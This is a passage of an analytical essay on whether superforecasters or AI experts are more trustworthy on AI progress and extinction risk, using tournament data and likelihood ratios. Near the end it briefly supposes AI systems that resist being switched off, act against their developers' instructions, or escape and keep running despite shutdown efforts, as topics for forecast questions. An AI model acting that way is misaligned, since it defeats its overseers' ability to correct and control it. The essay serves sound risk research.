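| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so a single misjudgement could explain the errors on all of them. Each result alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

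Experts predicted climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did, so they weren't better at predicting technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology.

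Some newer forecasts of AI have come closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was too low by 20 percentage points. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three years ahead, so the smaller errors don't show that forecasters have got better.

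Specialists can also underestimate the pace of AI progress. A researcher at METR wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software engineering forecasts she had published on 14 January 2026 seemed "much too conservative" within weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered the second round in August and September 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), also from the institute, reports that the two groups differ little on most questions and that where they differ, the experts expect more progress.

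Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert in that round gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

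The panel's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The panel's eighth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated a question from the first round about AI's effect on society by 2040.

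*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, criticises a question about scenarios for AI progress. To make the answers scoreable, the institute running the survey asked people to predict the panel's later judgement, but it reported the results as the chances of the scenarios themselves. An expert who distrusts the panel's judgement would give different answers for the two. The institute corrected its wording but held that its main findings were unaffected.

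### From faster AI to catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but they did not necessarily underestimate the danger. An AI system winning a gold medal in mathematics is evidence about what AI systems can do, but it does not settle whether very capable systems would kill a tenth of humanity.

In a survey after the tournament, participants gave the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, which makes it possible to estimate how much the speed of progress matters. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same extent. The figures are medians for those who responded.

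| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI. So if they were badly wrong about the pace of AI, their estimate of the danger should rise considerably. But it would still be half the experts' estimate without that assumption, and a sixth of their estimate with it. Assuming AGI reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates only from about nine to six, so most of their disagreement is about what AGI would do. The comparison is rough, because just over 20 AI experts answered and the later survey didn't define extinction precisely.

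Williams found a similar mismatch in biological risk between forecasts of events that could lead to extinction and forecasts of extinction itself. The median biorisk expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that each killed more than 1,000 people by 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 0.68. The experts' median forecast for biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero, also lower than the superforecasters'. Yet the experts put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, 100 times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

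Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes to extinction, or the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that deliberately releases a pathogen. In either case, accurate forecasts of laboratory escapes would be weak evidence of whose estimate of extinction risk is right.

### A century without a catastrophe

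Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose 2100 arrives and AI hasn't caused human extinction. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, so the evidence favours the superforecasters by a factor of

(1 − 0.0038) ÷ (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.027.

If someone trusted the two groups equally in 2022 and no catastrophe occurred in the next 78 years, they would then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of being right. For the odds to reach ten to one in the superforecasters' favour, 87 independent dangers with the same pair of forecasts would all have to fail to occur.

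| Event | Evidence for superforecasters if it doesn't happen | Evidence for experts if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 1.003 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 1.11 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1.03 to 1 | 7.9 to 1, with almost nobody left to notice |

The experts gave a 99.65% chance that AI would not cause even a catastrophe, let alone extinction, before 2031, so the world's survival until then would give little reason to trust sceptics over them. Forecasts of other events in the next few years could tell us more about whom to trust.

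### The case for each group

Superforecasters earned their label by making accurate forecasts on questions whose answers later became known. They are used to thinking in probabilities, which matters when the dispute is between estimates of 0.4% and 3%, and few have careers that depend on AI being dangerous. Hadshar suggests they may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists.

Superforecasters' record mostly concerns politics and economics over periods of up to two years. Hadshar notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike anything in the past, and AI catastrophe is all of these. Even on ordinary questions, their advantage over experts is less certain than its reputation suggests. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies of the question, and in the best of them forecasters and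 health professionals did about equally well. The review also calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, because the comparison behind that figure used a forecasting project's best method of combining answers.

In July 2026 the institute reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a forecasting test. If success on such questions were enough to settle who is right about catastrophe, these models' forecasts would deserve as much trust as the superforecasters', but hardly anyone would rely on them to judge whether AI is safe.

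The case for trusting specialists is that they know how AI systems work. A forecaster with no precedents to count needs some idea of the mechanism, such as how training could produce a system that resists being switched off. Specialists can also tell which obstacles to a catastrophe a better model will soon remove. AI's progress surprised them less than it surprised superforecasters, as one would expect if this knowledge helps with forecasting. However, specialists may have been concerned before they gained this knowledge, as may also be true of the respondents in Field's survey.

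The tournament's recruitment made this problem worse. The organisers looked for experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Readers of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger. Participants' estimates for different dangers were also highly correlated, so those who worried more about AI tended to worry more about nuclear weapons and pathogens.

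About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out of the tournament. One reader suggested that experts who join and stay in a months-long tournament on existential risk are probably unusually open to strange ideas. This is a guess, but the organisers could test it by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their accuracy on short-run questions, where the status quo usually holds. This selection removes people who repeatedly raise false alarms, but it could also remove people who are good at spotting the rare sudden change. Another reader pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that he had noticed only a few such cases and that he shared their view.

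Neither group has shown that it can distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject or were fluent in probability. But even a much smaller effect would be enough to cover the whole gap between the groups.

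### Questions that would separate them

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term measures that predict long-run outcomes well. A useful question has to resolve soon, get different answers from the two groups, and have an answer that bears on catastrophe.

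Many of the tournament's questions for 2030 can't show which group to trust, because the groups gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then, and nuclear experts gave 4.5%. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Participants also agreed much more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

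A better question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Either result would be further evidence of who understands the pace of AI. The 2030 results for employment, research spending and the software industry's share of the US economy would test forecasts of AI's effects on society. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on existential risk, which will be a fairer test of the superforecasters' skill than the two-year questions were.

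METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) shows how organisers can find out in advance which evidence would affect forecasts. Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI development. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Success on day-long tasks would hardly affect either group's estimate, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The month-long projects are therefore more useful evidence for an organiser who wants to know how fast AI will develop. But the two groups could agree about the speed of development and remain as far apart as ever on catastrophe, much as the participants in the adversarial collaboration did.

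Questions about smaller harms and failures of control would be closer to what the experts dispute. An organiser could ask whether, by 2030, an AI system acting against its developer's instructions will cause at least 100 deaths, whether an escaped system will keep running for a month despite efforts to stop it, or whether a safety method that works on today's models will fail on their successors. On biological risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute covered in a separate 2025 study of language models, the organiser could ask whether untrained people will complete the steps for making a dangerous pathogen in a supervised exercise that uses harmless substitutes.

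Suppose superforecasters gave such an event a 2% chance and experts gave it 20%. If it happened, the evidence would favour the experts by ten to one. If it didn't, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2 to one. If none of five independent events with these same forecasts happened, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by about 2.8 to one, which is far stronger evidence than a century without extinction would provide.

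An accident that kills 100 people is very different from one that kills 800 million, and a sceptic could reasonably expect the smaller accident to lead to better precautions. The organiser should therefore ask everyone in advance how each answer would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Otherwise either group could forecast less accurately on all five questions and then say that the questions had nothing to do with the real danger.
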